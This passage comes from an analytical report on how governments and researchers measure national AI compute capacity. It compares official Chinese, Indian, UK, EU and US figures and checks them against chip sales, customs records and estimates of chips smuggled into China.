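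The quarterly figures are more suspicious because China's reported total rose by 536 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025, about twice as much as in the quarter before or after. Many projects have year-end deadlines, so a burst of real installations could have caused the spike. An annual review that added sites the quarterly figures had missed could also have caused it. If real growth in that quarter was about 280 EFLOPS, in line with the quarters on either side, the other 250 or so came from counting existing sites that had been missed, and would make up almost a third of the half-year increase.

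Growth in the number of racks sped up at the same time. China added 2.75 million standard racks in the 18 months to June 2025 and another 2.88 million in the next six months. Data centers usually take two or three years to build, so a sudden wave of openings in late 2025 would have to come from projects that began around 2023. The ministry's June figure covered racks in "computing centers" (算力中心), while the data agency's December figure covered "computing facilities" (算力设施). The second term may be broader, or it could just be a different agency's wording.

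The ministry was also improving its data collection in these months. In August 2025 it connected ten provincial-level regions to a new computing power platform, which might have brought in sites that had not reported before.

Even so, most of the increase was probably real. Capacity has kept growing by roughly 300 to 400 EFLOPS a quarter since December, which would be hard to explain by better coverage alone. The December total is also somewhat below the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for China. If coverage did widen, the June figure of 788 EFLOPS was probably too low, and the December figure isn't necessarily too high.

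IDC and Inspur's forecast is weaker evidence. They expected China to reach 1,037.3 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, up 43%, and the official total had passed that by September. Their forecast may have been cautious, or the ministry may count equipment that they don't.

The official increase over this half-year was 102%, but it would be about 70% without the extra 250 EFLOPS, so the safest way to report growth is as a range.

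### Two agencies, two figures for June 2026

The ministry's and the data agency's totals agreed closely until the middle of 2026. In a speech in August 2025, the head of the data agency, Liu Liehong, gave a total of 780,000 PFLOPS (780 EFLOPS), compared with the ministry's 788 EFLOPS (China Daily, 2025). Their totals for December 2025 and March 2026 were the same apart from rounding.

The ministry announced computing power of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026. On August 28, Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, a research institute under the data agency, gave a figure of 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). His figure is higher by 215 EFLOPS, or about 217,000 H100-equivalents.

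A change in precision can't explain the 10% gap, since switching from FP16 to FP8 would roughly double the figure. A different starting point can't explain it either, because Hu said the new total was 50.9% higher than at the end of 2025, which works out to a base of 1,590, the ministry's number.

Hu may have given a newer figure with an old date. If the ministry's total grew steadily between June and September, it passed 2,400 EFLOPS in mid-August, about ten days before the speech. But 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* attributes that figure (2,450 EFLOPS) to the data agency for July. On the same assumption of steady growth, the ministry's total at the end of July would have been only about 2,320 EFLOPS. 0dev is a news aggregator and a weak source, but if it is right, the agency's figure was higher than the ministry's for two months in a row.

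That would point to a difference in coverage. The agency might include sites that reported late, or capacity that the ministry doesn't yet count as in use. Neither body seems to have publicly explained the gap. Until one does, 2,185 is the better figure for June because it belongs to a series from a single publisher. Anyone citing it should add that another official source gives a figure 10% higher.

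### What the national platform can see

The data agency has a national platform for monitoring computing power and directing work to it. According to CGTN (2026), the platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS at the end of March 2026, about 73% of the national total of 1.88 million. For the remaining 510,000 PFLOPS, equal to more than 500,000 H100s, officials must have relied on reports from operators or on estimates.

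The connected share may have fallen since. 0dev reports that 1.45 million of China's 2.45 million PFLOPS were connected in July, or 59%. By those figures, China added 570,000 PFLOPS in four months, but its connected capacity grew by only 80,000.

The ministry's own system, the China Computing Power Platform, seems to be separate. By August 2025 it had connected ten regions: Shanxi, Liaoning, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Henan, Qinghai, Ningxia and Xinjiang. It had not connected Beijing and Guangdong, which are among the largest users of computing power, or Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Gansu, where the government has been concentrating new data centers. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, which suggests that it had connected more provinces by then, though not necessarily every data center in them.

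A platform that directs work to data centers needs data on roughly how much capacity each center has and how much of it is free. The platform could therefore be a much better source than a yearly form, because officials could compare a center's stated capacity with the work it accepts. It is unclear whether they do. The platform might also just store the number each operator entered when it joined, in which case its total would be no more reliable than a survey's.

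Even if every center in China were connected, the platform would miss some computing power. It wouldn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or other countries, and an operator with smuggled chips would have good reason not to register them. Large internet companies, which accounted for 52% of China's intelligent computing power in CAICT's data for 2023, run many clusters for their own use and have little to gain from a system that sends them other people's work. Their clusters may make up much of the unconnected capacity, although the agency gave no breakdown in these figures.

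Regional totals would be a partial check on the national one. Shanxi reported 32 EFLOPS and 514,000 standard racks in mid-2025, or 4.1% of the country's intelligent computing power and 4.7% of its racks. If every province published both figures for the same date and precision, anyone could compare the sums with the ministry's totals. A sudden jump in one province would also be easier to trace to a new data center or a change in reporting than a national jump of 536 EFLOPS.

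## What other governments publish, and why they report as they do

China's ministry publishes one total for the whole country. Other governments mostly report the AI compute they pay for or hope to attract, in a unit that suits the policy. India subsidizes GPU rental, so it counts GPUs. The United Kingdom gives the speed of its public research machines, but it measures private data centers in gigawatts, since they need land and grid connections. The United States seems to publish no national total, and it is preparing a data center survey about electricity.

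| Government | Figure | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 38,231 GPUs (March 2026) | Subsidized rental pool | "Onboarded" |
| United Kingdom | 22 "AI exaflops," with a target of 420 by 2030 | Public research machines | Running, then planned |
| United Kingdom | About 2 GW, with a target of 6 GW by 2030 | "AI-capable" data centers | Estimated, then planned |
| European Union | About 100,000 chips per site | AI gigafactories | Planned |
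| South Korea | More than 260,000 GPUs | Government and four companies | Planned |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | One campus in Abu Dhabi | Mostly planned |
| United States | None | | |

### India

The IndiaAI Mission, the government program behind India's figure, relies on private companies for its chips. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that 14 providers offer more than 38,000 GPUs through a government portal, from data centers in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar. Officials call these chips "onboarded" or "empanelled," which means that their provider has joined the scheme. The chips may not have power or customers.

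Officials have also described the pool as if it were the country's whole stock. One announcement on the government's Digital India site put India's "national compute capacity" at over 34,000 GPUs. That matches the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved by June 2025, when only about half were in place, so the announcement probably counted approved chips rather than installed ones. It also left out any GPUs that Indian companies ran for themselves.

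India's latest GPU total is uncertain. Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) reports that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in February 2026 that 20,000 more GPUs would arrive within weeks. *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, a trade report from around the middle of the year, gives a new total of 62,000 and a goal of 200,000. Digital India still lists "more than 38 thousand," though the dates on its pages are a weak guide to how current that figure is. Without an official statement of the 62,000 total, the safest figure is the 38,231 reported in March in *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

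India seems to use "GPU" for any AI chip, including AMD's and Intel's. PIB describes the GPUs as "high-end," which isn't a technical threshold.

A conversion to H100-equivalents is therefore very rough. The first round included 12,896 H100s, which leaves about 25,300 chips of other or unknown models. At dense FP16, the pool would come to about 21,000 H100-equivalents if all of those chips were as slow as an A100, and about 70,000 if they were all as fast as a B200. The true figure is probably well inside this range, but only a list of chips by model would narrow it.

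### The United Kingdom

The UK has a clearer public target, though its unit is unclear. In a press release, the government promises that the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, will reach 420 "AI exaFLOP" by 2030. It compares one second of the machines' work to a billion people working for 13,316 years. The numbers match if each person does one calculation a second, so an "AI exaFLOP" is 10^18 operations per second. The comparison doesn't show the precision of those operations or whether the speed assumes sparsity.

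*UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial map, puts the published capacity so far at 22 AI exaflops, of which 21 come from a machine called Isambard-AI and 1 from another called Dawn. The map shows 22 facilities, 17 of them operating, so the sum is a minimum. The number of H100-equivalents depends on the basis:

| Basis | 22 AI exaflops | 420 AI exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 | 22,000 | 425,000 |
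| Dense FP8, or FP16 with sparsity | 11,000 | 212,000 |
| FP8 with sparsity | 5,600 | 106,000 |

Isambard-AI's chip count suggests that "AI exaflops" are measured as in the bottom row. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each containing a GPU of the H100's generation. At the H100's speed of 3,958 TFLOP/s for FP8 with sparsity, they total 21.6 exaflops. An "AI exaflop" is therefore about a quarter of an exaflop at dense FP16.

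The target probably uses the same basis. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* commits more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, and 20 times 21 is 420. However, the unit doesn't specify a precision. Reaching 420 would take about 47,000 B300s at 8 bits with sparsity, but only about 23,000 at 4 bits.

The UK government also uses "exaFLOPs" to mean a total number of operations rather than a speed. Its *Compute Evidence Annex* counts AI models whose training took more than "100,000 exaFLOPs," or 10^23 operations. Machines running at a full 420 exaflops would do that many operations in about four minutes.

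The roadmap's target for private data centers is at least 6 GW of "AI-capable" capacity by 2030. RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030* describes this as triple the current estimate, which would be about 2 GW. That is close to the evidence annex's figure of 1.8 GW of computing equipment in 2024, which comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. The target relies partly on "AI growth zones," areas where the government speeds up approval for sites of 500 megawatts or more. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, published soon after the roadmap, judged that the country was unlikely to reach 6 GW at the current pace of construction.

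Gigawatts of AI-capable capacity can't be converted into a number of chips. At about 1,000 watts per chip, the UK's 2 GW would power 2 million chips, which would be a tenth of the world's AI compute if each were an H100. But in Pilz and colleagues' data, all countries other than the United States and China together had only about a tenth. Most of the UK's capacity must therefore be running other equipment or sitting unused until AI chips arrive.

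The public machines are a very small part of the country's computing. By the same rule of thumb, 5,600 H100s draw about 6 MW, or 0.3% of 2 GW. But the press release calls the 420 exaflops "the UK's compute capacity," much as the Indian announcement did with its rental pool. Both headline numbers cover only public programs. India's pool is roughly 4 to 13 times the size of the UK's public machines, provided that all of India's chips are installed.

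### The European Union, South Korea and the Emirates

The European Commission's plan for AI gigafactories, announced in 2025, specifies about 100,000 advanced chips per site, which would make each about four times the size of the publicly supported "AI factories" Europe was then setting up. A gigafactory would have 100,000 H100-equivalents with H100s and about 230,000 with B300s. Even with B300s, it would be smaller than xAI's Colossus 1.

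EU law also requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year, but the public sees only aggregated results. Neither these reports nor a count of the planned gigafactories would give a total for AI compute in Europe, because the reports don't separate AI from other work and the count would leave out private companies' chips.

South Korea's best-known figure combines public and private plans. In October 2025, Nvidia and the Korean government announced that the country would get more than 260,000 GPUs. The government's share was about 50,000, and most of the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. If every chip were a B200, the total would be about 590,000 H100-equivalents. This total counts future deliveries, so it can't be compared with India's pool or with Isambard-AI.

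The United Arab Emirates announces its plans in gigawatts but needs American permission to import the chips. At the reported allowance of 100,000 chips a year, filling the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with 2.5 million GPUs would take 25 years. The allowance may well grow, but for now the 5 GW figure measures the land and power set aside for chips, and the UAE has no known permission to buy most of them.

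### The American rule on large clusters

Economists at the US Federal Reserve had to use Epoch AI's data for their study of AI infrastructure, which suggests that no official American total for AI compute exists. But the government has published estimates of data centers' electricity use. The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024), for example, projects that it will double or triple by 2028.

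The US government once began collecting figures on compute. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to leading AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September.

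The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), applied to clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have notified BIS every quarter about clusters they were acquiring or planned to acquire within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters after its last report.

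BIS was careful about some details of counting. It excluded sparsity and specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. But it set no precision, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold varied widely:

| Chip and basis | Chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|
| H100, dense FP16 | 101,000 |
| H100, dense FP8 | 51,000 |
| B300, dense 4-bit | 7,400 |

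The last row matters only if 4-bit arithmetic counts as "AI training," which the proposal left open.

Even a final rule would not have produced a national total. Clusters below its thresholds would have gone unreported, and BIS thought that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded them. The rule also covered American companies' foreign branches, so a sum of the reports would have included some machines outside the United States. The draft listed four topics for BIS's follow-up questions, all about AI models: their training, the protection of their weights, their safety tests and their reliability. BIS could also have asked about chips, but the draft didn't require it to.

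President Trump revoked Biden's order, which the proposed rule was meant to carry out, on January 20, 2025 (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). BIS still listed the rule among those at the final stage in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The rule is missing from a 2026 summary of the department's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. That summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission doesn't prove that BIS withdrew the proposal, but there is no sign that BIS ever issued it.

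Trump's order did not revoke the 2012 executive order through which BIS received its power to survey industry, so the repeal ended the instruction to collect data on clusters but did not by itself end BIS's power to collect it.

### A federal survey of data centers

On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, proposed a survey that would reach many more sites. Every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment would fill out a yearly form. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents and plans to start in 2027 by collecting the previous year's data. The form covers separate buildings, clearly marked areas inside other buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

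One megawatt can power at most about 1,000 AI chips, whereas the BIS threshold was equivalent to 51,000 or 101,000 H100s. However, the EIA wants to know about electricity. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked for a mandatory survey, citing local communities and utility bills (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A site's electricity use limits how many AI chips it can be running but doesn't show how many there are, because the site may also run ordinary servers.

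The EIA may still ask about something closer to compute. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies with data centers. EIA (2026) listed "server metrics" among the topics. If companies reported their servers by type on the national form, officials could roughly estimate the number of AI chips. The November notice does not list the questions.

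It is also unclear whether companies will have to answer. In an April letter to Warren, EIA (2026) said that the pilots were voluntary under their legal approval and that it planned to follow them with a mandatory survey. According to Voltgrid News, the November notice doesn't say whether the new form is mandatory. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office.

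### The OECD's cloud indicator

The OECD has tried to compare countries' AI compute without waiting for their governments to count it. Its original plan in 2021 excluded the public cloud, but its current indicator covers only the public cloud, because cloud companies publish what they offer for rent and where. *The geography of AI compute* presents the project as a way to put the OECD's 2023 blueprint into practice.

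For the first version, Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, counted cloud regions, the areas in which a provider groups its data centers. The OECD now uses a smaller unit called an availability zone, which contains one or more data centers. Software queries each provider's public catalog and records which chips customers can rent in each zone. The OECD then puts the zone in one of four tiers according to its best chip:

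| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train, adapt and run AI models | A100, H100, B300 |
| 2 | Adapt and run models | A10, V100 |
| 3 | Run models only | T4, Amazon's Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Tesla P100, Tesla M60 |

Zones without any GPUs form a separate category.

The OECD acknowledges that the indicator shows whether a chip is available but not how many there are. A zone with eight A100s gets the same grade as one with 100,000 B300s, although each B300 is about seven times as fast as an A100. The OECD also publishes the share of each country's zones in each tier, which can also mislead. A country with only two zones, both in the top tier, scores 100%, while a country with 20 of its 40 zones in the top tier scores 50%. Such data can't be reliably converted to H100-equivalents.

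The indicator's other limit is its coverage. It includes Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the European provider Exoscale, but not yet Oracle, CoreWeave or Huawei. It also omits companies' private clusters, including Meta's, because they don't appear in rental catalogs. The indicator is useful for narrower questions, such as whether a startup can rent a training chip from a data center in its own country. The OECD plans to add data on energy and data center capacity, which would give some idea of scale.

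### Reasons to report high

The best evidence of exaggeration comes from requests to connect data centers to the grid. American developers must file these requests with a utility, and many have filed them for projects they may never build. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Vistra, a power company, as saying that the queues of requests were "overstated across the country" because of developers' speculation. A company that sells electricity usually benefits when investors expect high demand, so its chief executive had little reason to understate the queues.

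Regulators and utilities have begun to respond to speculative data center projects. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special electricity tariffs for very large customers and other measures to weed out such projects. One obstacle is that American utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so a utility that expects more demand can justify building more.

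These are private exaggerations, but they enter national figures when someone adds up announced projects, as TRG Datacenters almost certainly did for the Emirates. Governments can give their own officials a similar incentive. Chinese local officials, for example, can meet their targets for investment, racks and PFLOPS without finding any customers.

There is less evidence of why national governments choose flattering numbers. India's minister announced the 20,000 extra GPUs at an international AI summit in New Delhi, and the UK's roadmap mentions £44 billion of private investment alongside the government's own plans. Both governments clearly want to attract attention and money, but that doesn't show that anyone set out to inflate a figure. A press officer could have produced the same result by copying a program's headline number and calling it national capacity.

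A low figure can also help a government secure a budget for chips, which gives it some reason to emphasize a shortage. The Tony Blair Institute calls Britain's situation "dire" in a paper that argues for more AI infrastructure, though that aim is no reason to doubt the paper's numbers.

### Reasons to report low, or not at all

Companies treat their capacity as a trade secret, and American law protects much of what they tell the government. The proposed BIS rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. The EIA will publish only aggregates, under a separate law on statistical confidentiality.

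Aggregation protects individual companies' figures much better with the EIA's 1,400 respondents than it would have with BIS's 15 or fewer. If two companies owned most of the reported compute, each could closely estimate the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. BIS might therefore have had to keep even a national total confidential.

Governments also withhold figures for security reasons. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. A list of the largest clusters, with locations and capacities, would help anyone planning sabotage or theft. Military computing is even harder to count, and the OECD's task force excluded it. A published national total is therefore likely to cover only civilian machines, even when it isn't labeled that way.

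Export controls give some owners a strong reason to hide chips. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is even roughly right, many operators there have hardware that would be risky to declare in detail. Evidence that a government has understated its total because of the controls is harder to find. The American caps on chip exports by country might have tested this, since a country near its cap would have had reason to report fewer chips. But the United States announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the caps and, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains, has not enforced them since.

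The time and money that reporting takes are a weak excuse for not doing it. The EIA estimates that its form will take about 8.7 hours to complete, or roughly $830 per respondent at the agency's hourly rate. BIS expected its new respondents to spend 5,000 hours a year in total, or more than 300 hours each if there were 15 of them, but most of its questions were about AI models. A company that already keeps an inventory could add its count of each AI chip model to the EIA's form in little extra time. It would have much more reason to object to disclosing those counts than to the time spent reporting them.

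## Checking a figure against chip sales and trade records

An outsider who can't see the operators' inventories can start with chip sales. Five companies design most of the world's AI chips, and investors expect regular reports on their sales. Chips that cross a border should also leave a customs record. Neither source gives a national total directly, but together they can show whether an official figure is plausible.

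### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's sales data starts from money because chipmakers rarely disclose how many chips they sell. For each quarter, You and colleagues estimate Nvidia's sales like this:

> chips of one model = (revenue from AI computing × that model's share) ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia reports computing revenue separately from networking revenue. Its computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The researchers assume that 95–99% of this came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. They estimate each chip model's share mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, for example that Blackwell chips had reached "nearly 70%" of computing revenue by April 2025. Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia publishes no current price list. The researchers use press reports and analysts' estimates to set a range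 for each model, such as $25,000–32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024 and $33,000–42,000 for a B200 in its usual rack-scale form.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia sold about $11 billion of Blackwell chips. That would be 262,000 chips at $42,000 each, or 333,000 at $33,000 each. Each chip in this form counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the quarter's sales come to between 650,000 and 830,000 H100-equivalents.

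The full model has several uncertain inputs, and combining all their extreme values would give a range too wide to use. You and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing repeatedly at random from each input's range, as they do for Huawei's chip speeds. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is the published range. For A100s sold in early 2022, the simulation gives about 148,000 chips, with a range of 113,000 to 191,000.

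The simulation covers only the uncertainty the researchers put into it. In January 2026 they revised their assumptions about Google's TPUs, whose numbers they estimate from Broadcom's revenue and a model of what each chip costs to make. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their estimated total computing power by 36%, mainly because the researchers now assume that Google switched to faster chips sooner. For Amazon's chips, they start from an estimate of 1.3 million Trainium2s at two large campuses, based on satellite images and company statements, and assume that these are about half of the total.

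Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* provides another check by calculating the amounts of silicon wafers, memory and advanced packaging that the estimated chips would have needed, and comparing them with estimates of supply. If the chips would have needed more packaging than the industry could provide, the sales estimate must be too high. The comparison is less likely to reveal an estimate that is too low, because leftover components may be in storage or in other products.

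### The test against Nvidia's own numbers

Jensen Huang's October 2025 statement on chip sales, which excludes sales to China, allows a direct test. Huang counted the two dies in each Blackwell chip separately, so the Blackwell figure here is half of his.

| Shipped through October 2025 | Model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
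| Both, in chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100-equivalents | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

The errors partly cancel. You and colleagues may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper and set Blackwell prices too high. They used the prices of rack-scale systems, so if many customers bought cheaper versions, the same revenue would represent more chips.

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had found a mistake in their code that made some prices too high. Correcting it raised their estimate of Hopper chips above what Nvidia had apparently sold, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. They had therefore partly fitted the model to the sales figure now used to test it. The Blackwell comparison is a better test, and its 15% error is a reasonable guide to how far off an estimate can be, even for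 a company that discloses a lot.

### How many chips Huawei made

For Huawei's Ascend chips, You et al. compare other analysts' production estimates instead of using revenue. Those estimates differ by a factor of four for 2025. The last column uses You et al.'s own figure in their row and converts the other estimates at the chips' usual 16-bit speeds.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
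|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 570,000 |
| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 | 65,000–160,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Until the United States tightened its rules, Huawei got much of its silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and also imported memory. A count limited to all-Chinese chips would help someone judge what China's factories can do alone. A figure for national capacity should also include chips made with imported silicon, because they work just as well.

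You et al. give a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. Bernstein's estimate is outside that range, and the Commerce Department's is far outside it. The researchers trusted SemiAnalysis more because of its detail and its expertise in semiconductors. That choice may well be right, but their range mostly shows the uncertainty that remains after making it.

These differences have little effect on the world total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The gap between 530,000 and the highest reading of the Commerce Department's figure is about 370,000 H100-equivalents, which is 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 but about a fifth of China's total.

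### From world sales to national shares

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched on October 27, 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate which countries the chips went to. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

The method depends on tracing chips from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US takes over 70% of the world's AI compute"). 何 also reports that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power. On those figures, the average chip in China would be about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so these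 details are less certain than the headline shares.

In principle, the calculation for any country is simple:

> compute added = imports − exports + domestic production

A count based on imports should subtract exports because the same chip can cross several borders. A manufacturer might ship GPUs from Taiwan to Mexico, build them into servers there, and send the servers to Texas. Adding up every country's imports would count those GPUs twice. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, finds that Mexico is a key partner for both US imports and exports of AI-related goods.

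AI chips are hard to find in trade records. Customs agencies classify goods with codes whose first six digits are the same worldwide, and none of those codes is just for AI chips.

| Code | What it covers | AI hardware in it |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers as separate chips | GPUs before anyone mounts them on a board |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Nvidia's accelerators and graphics cards |
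| 8471.50 | Processing units | Nvidia's complete systems, along with ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some shipments that look like AI chips |

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives Nvidia's classification and notes that codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

A country's rank among chip importers can depend on which trade code is used. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade data site OEC, uses code 8542.31 to rank chip importers in 2023. Hong Kong comes first, followed by China, Singapore and South Korea, and the United States has a relatively small share. This list understates US purchases of AI hardware because most AI chips enter the country inside servers, which have a different code. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) finds the same problem for chips of all kinds. The United States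 reported importing $40 billion of chips in 2023, about 3% of world imports. Those imports and domestic production together account for only about half of the chips the country consumed.

Waugh made a finer classification by using a language model to sort the ten-digit product codes in US trade data. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and their imports had grown 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for everything else. The category includes all products used to build and run AI data centers, so it is a good guide to the AI boom but can't be used to count chips.

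Customs records also don't show what happened to the chips after they arrived. They may be in storage, or their owner may have sold them abroad. Hong Kong is a particular problem because trade statistics treat it as separate from mainland China. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Their combined peak speed equals that of the same number of H100s. An estimate that combines the two territories would include them, though no data center on the mainland could use them yet.

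### Comparing two countries' records

A shipment should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's records. Economists call the trading partner's records "mirror data," and a large mismatch can reveal trade that one side missed or misreported. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments in 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz calls the $3.2 billion gap "consistent with" smuggling, though lawful trade also produces gaps.

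One common reason trade records disagree is that countries record origins differently. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain that China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's records and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

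The same rule could produce the Malaysian gap without any smuggling, because Malaysia makes servers. TrendForce describes factories in the state of Johor owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn and the American company Super Micro. Super Micro's plant can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. If a distributor in Singapore bought ordinary servers from Johor and resold them to China, Malaysia would record exports to Singapore and China would record imports from Malaysia. The two customs agencies might also put the same machine under different codes. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. These last two differences are far too small to explain a ratio of more than six to one.

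Prices can help show what the shipments contained. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of China's server imports from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, much more than ordinary servers cost. A server with eight B200s at $30,000 to $40,000 each would cost between $330,000 and $440,000 if the other parts add 38%, the figure one analysis uses for an H100 server. The two ranges match well, but the average import price jumped only in 2026, so the match is better evidence about the 2026 shipments than about the gap that Juniewicz found.

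Even if the whole $3.2 billion were AI servers, it would account for only part of the smuggling that researchers suspect. It would buy about 91,000 H100s at $35,000 each, including each GPU's share of the server. It could instead buy 64,000 B200s at $400,000 per eight-GPU server, equivalent to about 145,000 H100s. If the declared values include a black-market markup, the GPU counts are lower.

### Estimating smuggled compute

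Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the number in two ways, one based on chips that disappeared from lawful trade and the other on chips for sale in China.

The diversion method starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Two cases make up about 90% of that total, and prosecutors had not yet proved most of the allegations in court. The researchers reduce the total to account for claims that may be wrong and chips that may never have reached China. They then divide the result by the share of smuggling they think becomes public. For example, if 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and made up a quarter of all those smuggled there, the true total would be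 600,000.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25% but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. With the same 150,000, a 10% rate gives a total of 1.5 million, and an 80% rate gives about 190,000. Nobody has measured this rate for AI chips, and Epoch AI relied partly on studies of how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered. The median estimate for the diversion route is 530,000.

The resale route multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't go through a seller. It largely follows earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that also published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The inputs are again very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000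 chips a year. The median result is 700,000 chips.

Both routes should give the same total, because every smuggled chip has to leave lawful trade and then reach a user in China, so comparing them is a useful check. A bad guess about detection would distort only the diversion figure, and sellers who boasted to journalists would distort only the resale figure. If the results had been 100,000 and 5 million, at least one would be badly wrong.

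Still, the test was fairly easy to pass. The diversion range runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million and the resale range from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so the two would have overlapped even if their medians had been much further apart. The estimates also share some evidence, because several cases appear in both. Epoch AI's combined range is narrower than either one because it averaged random draws from the two models. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the models' errors are independent.

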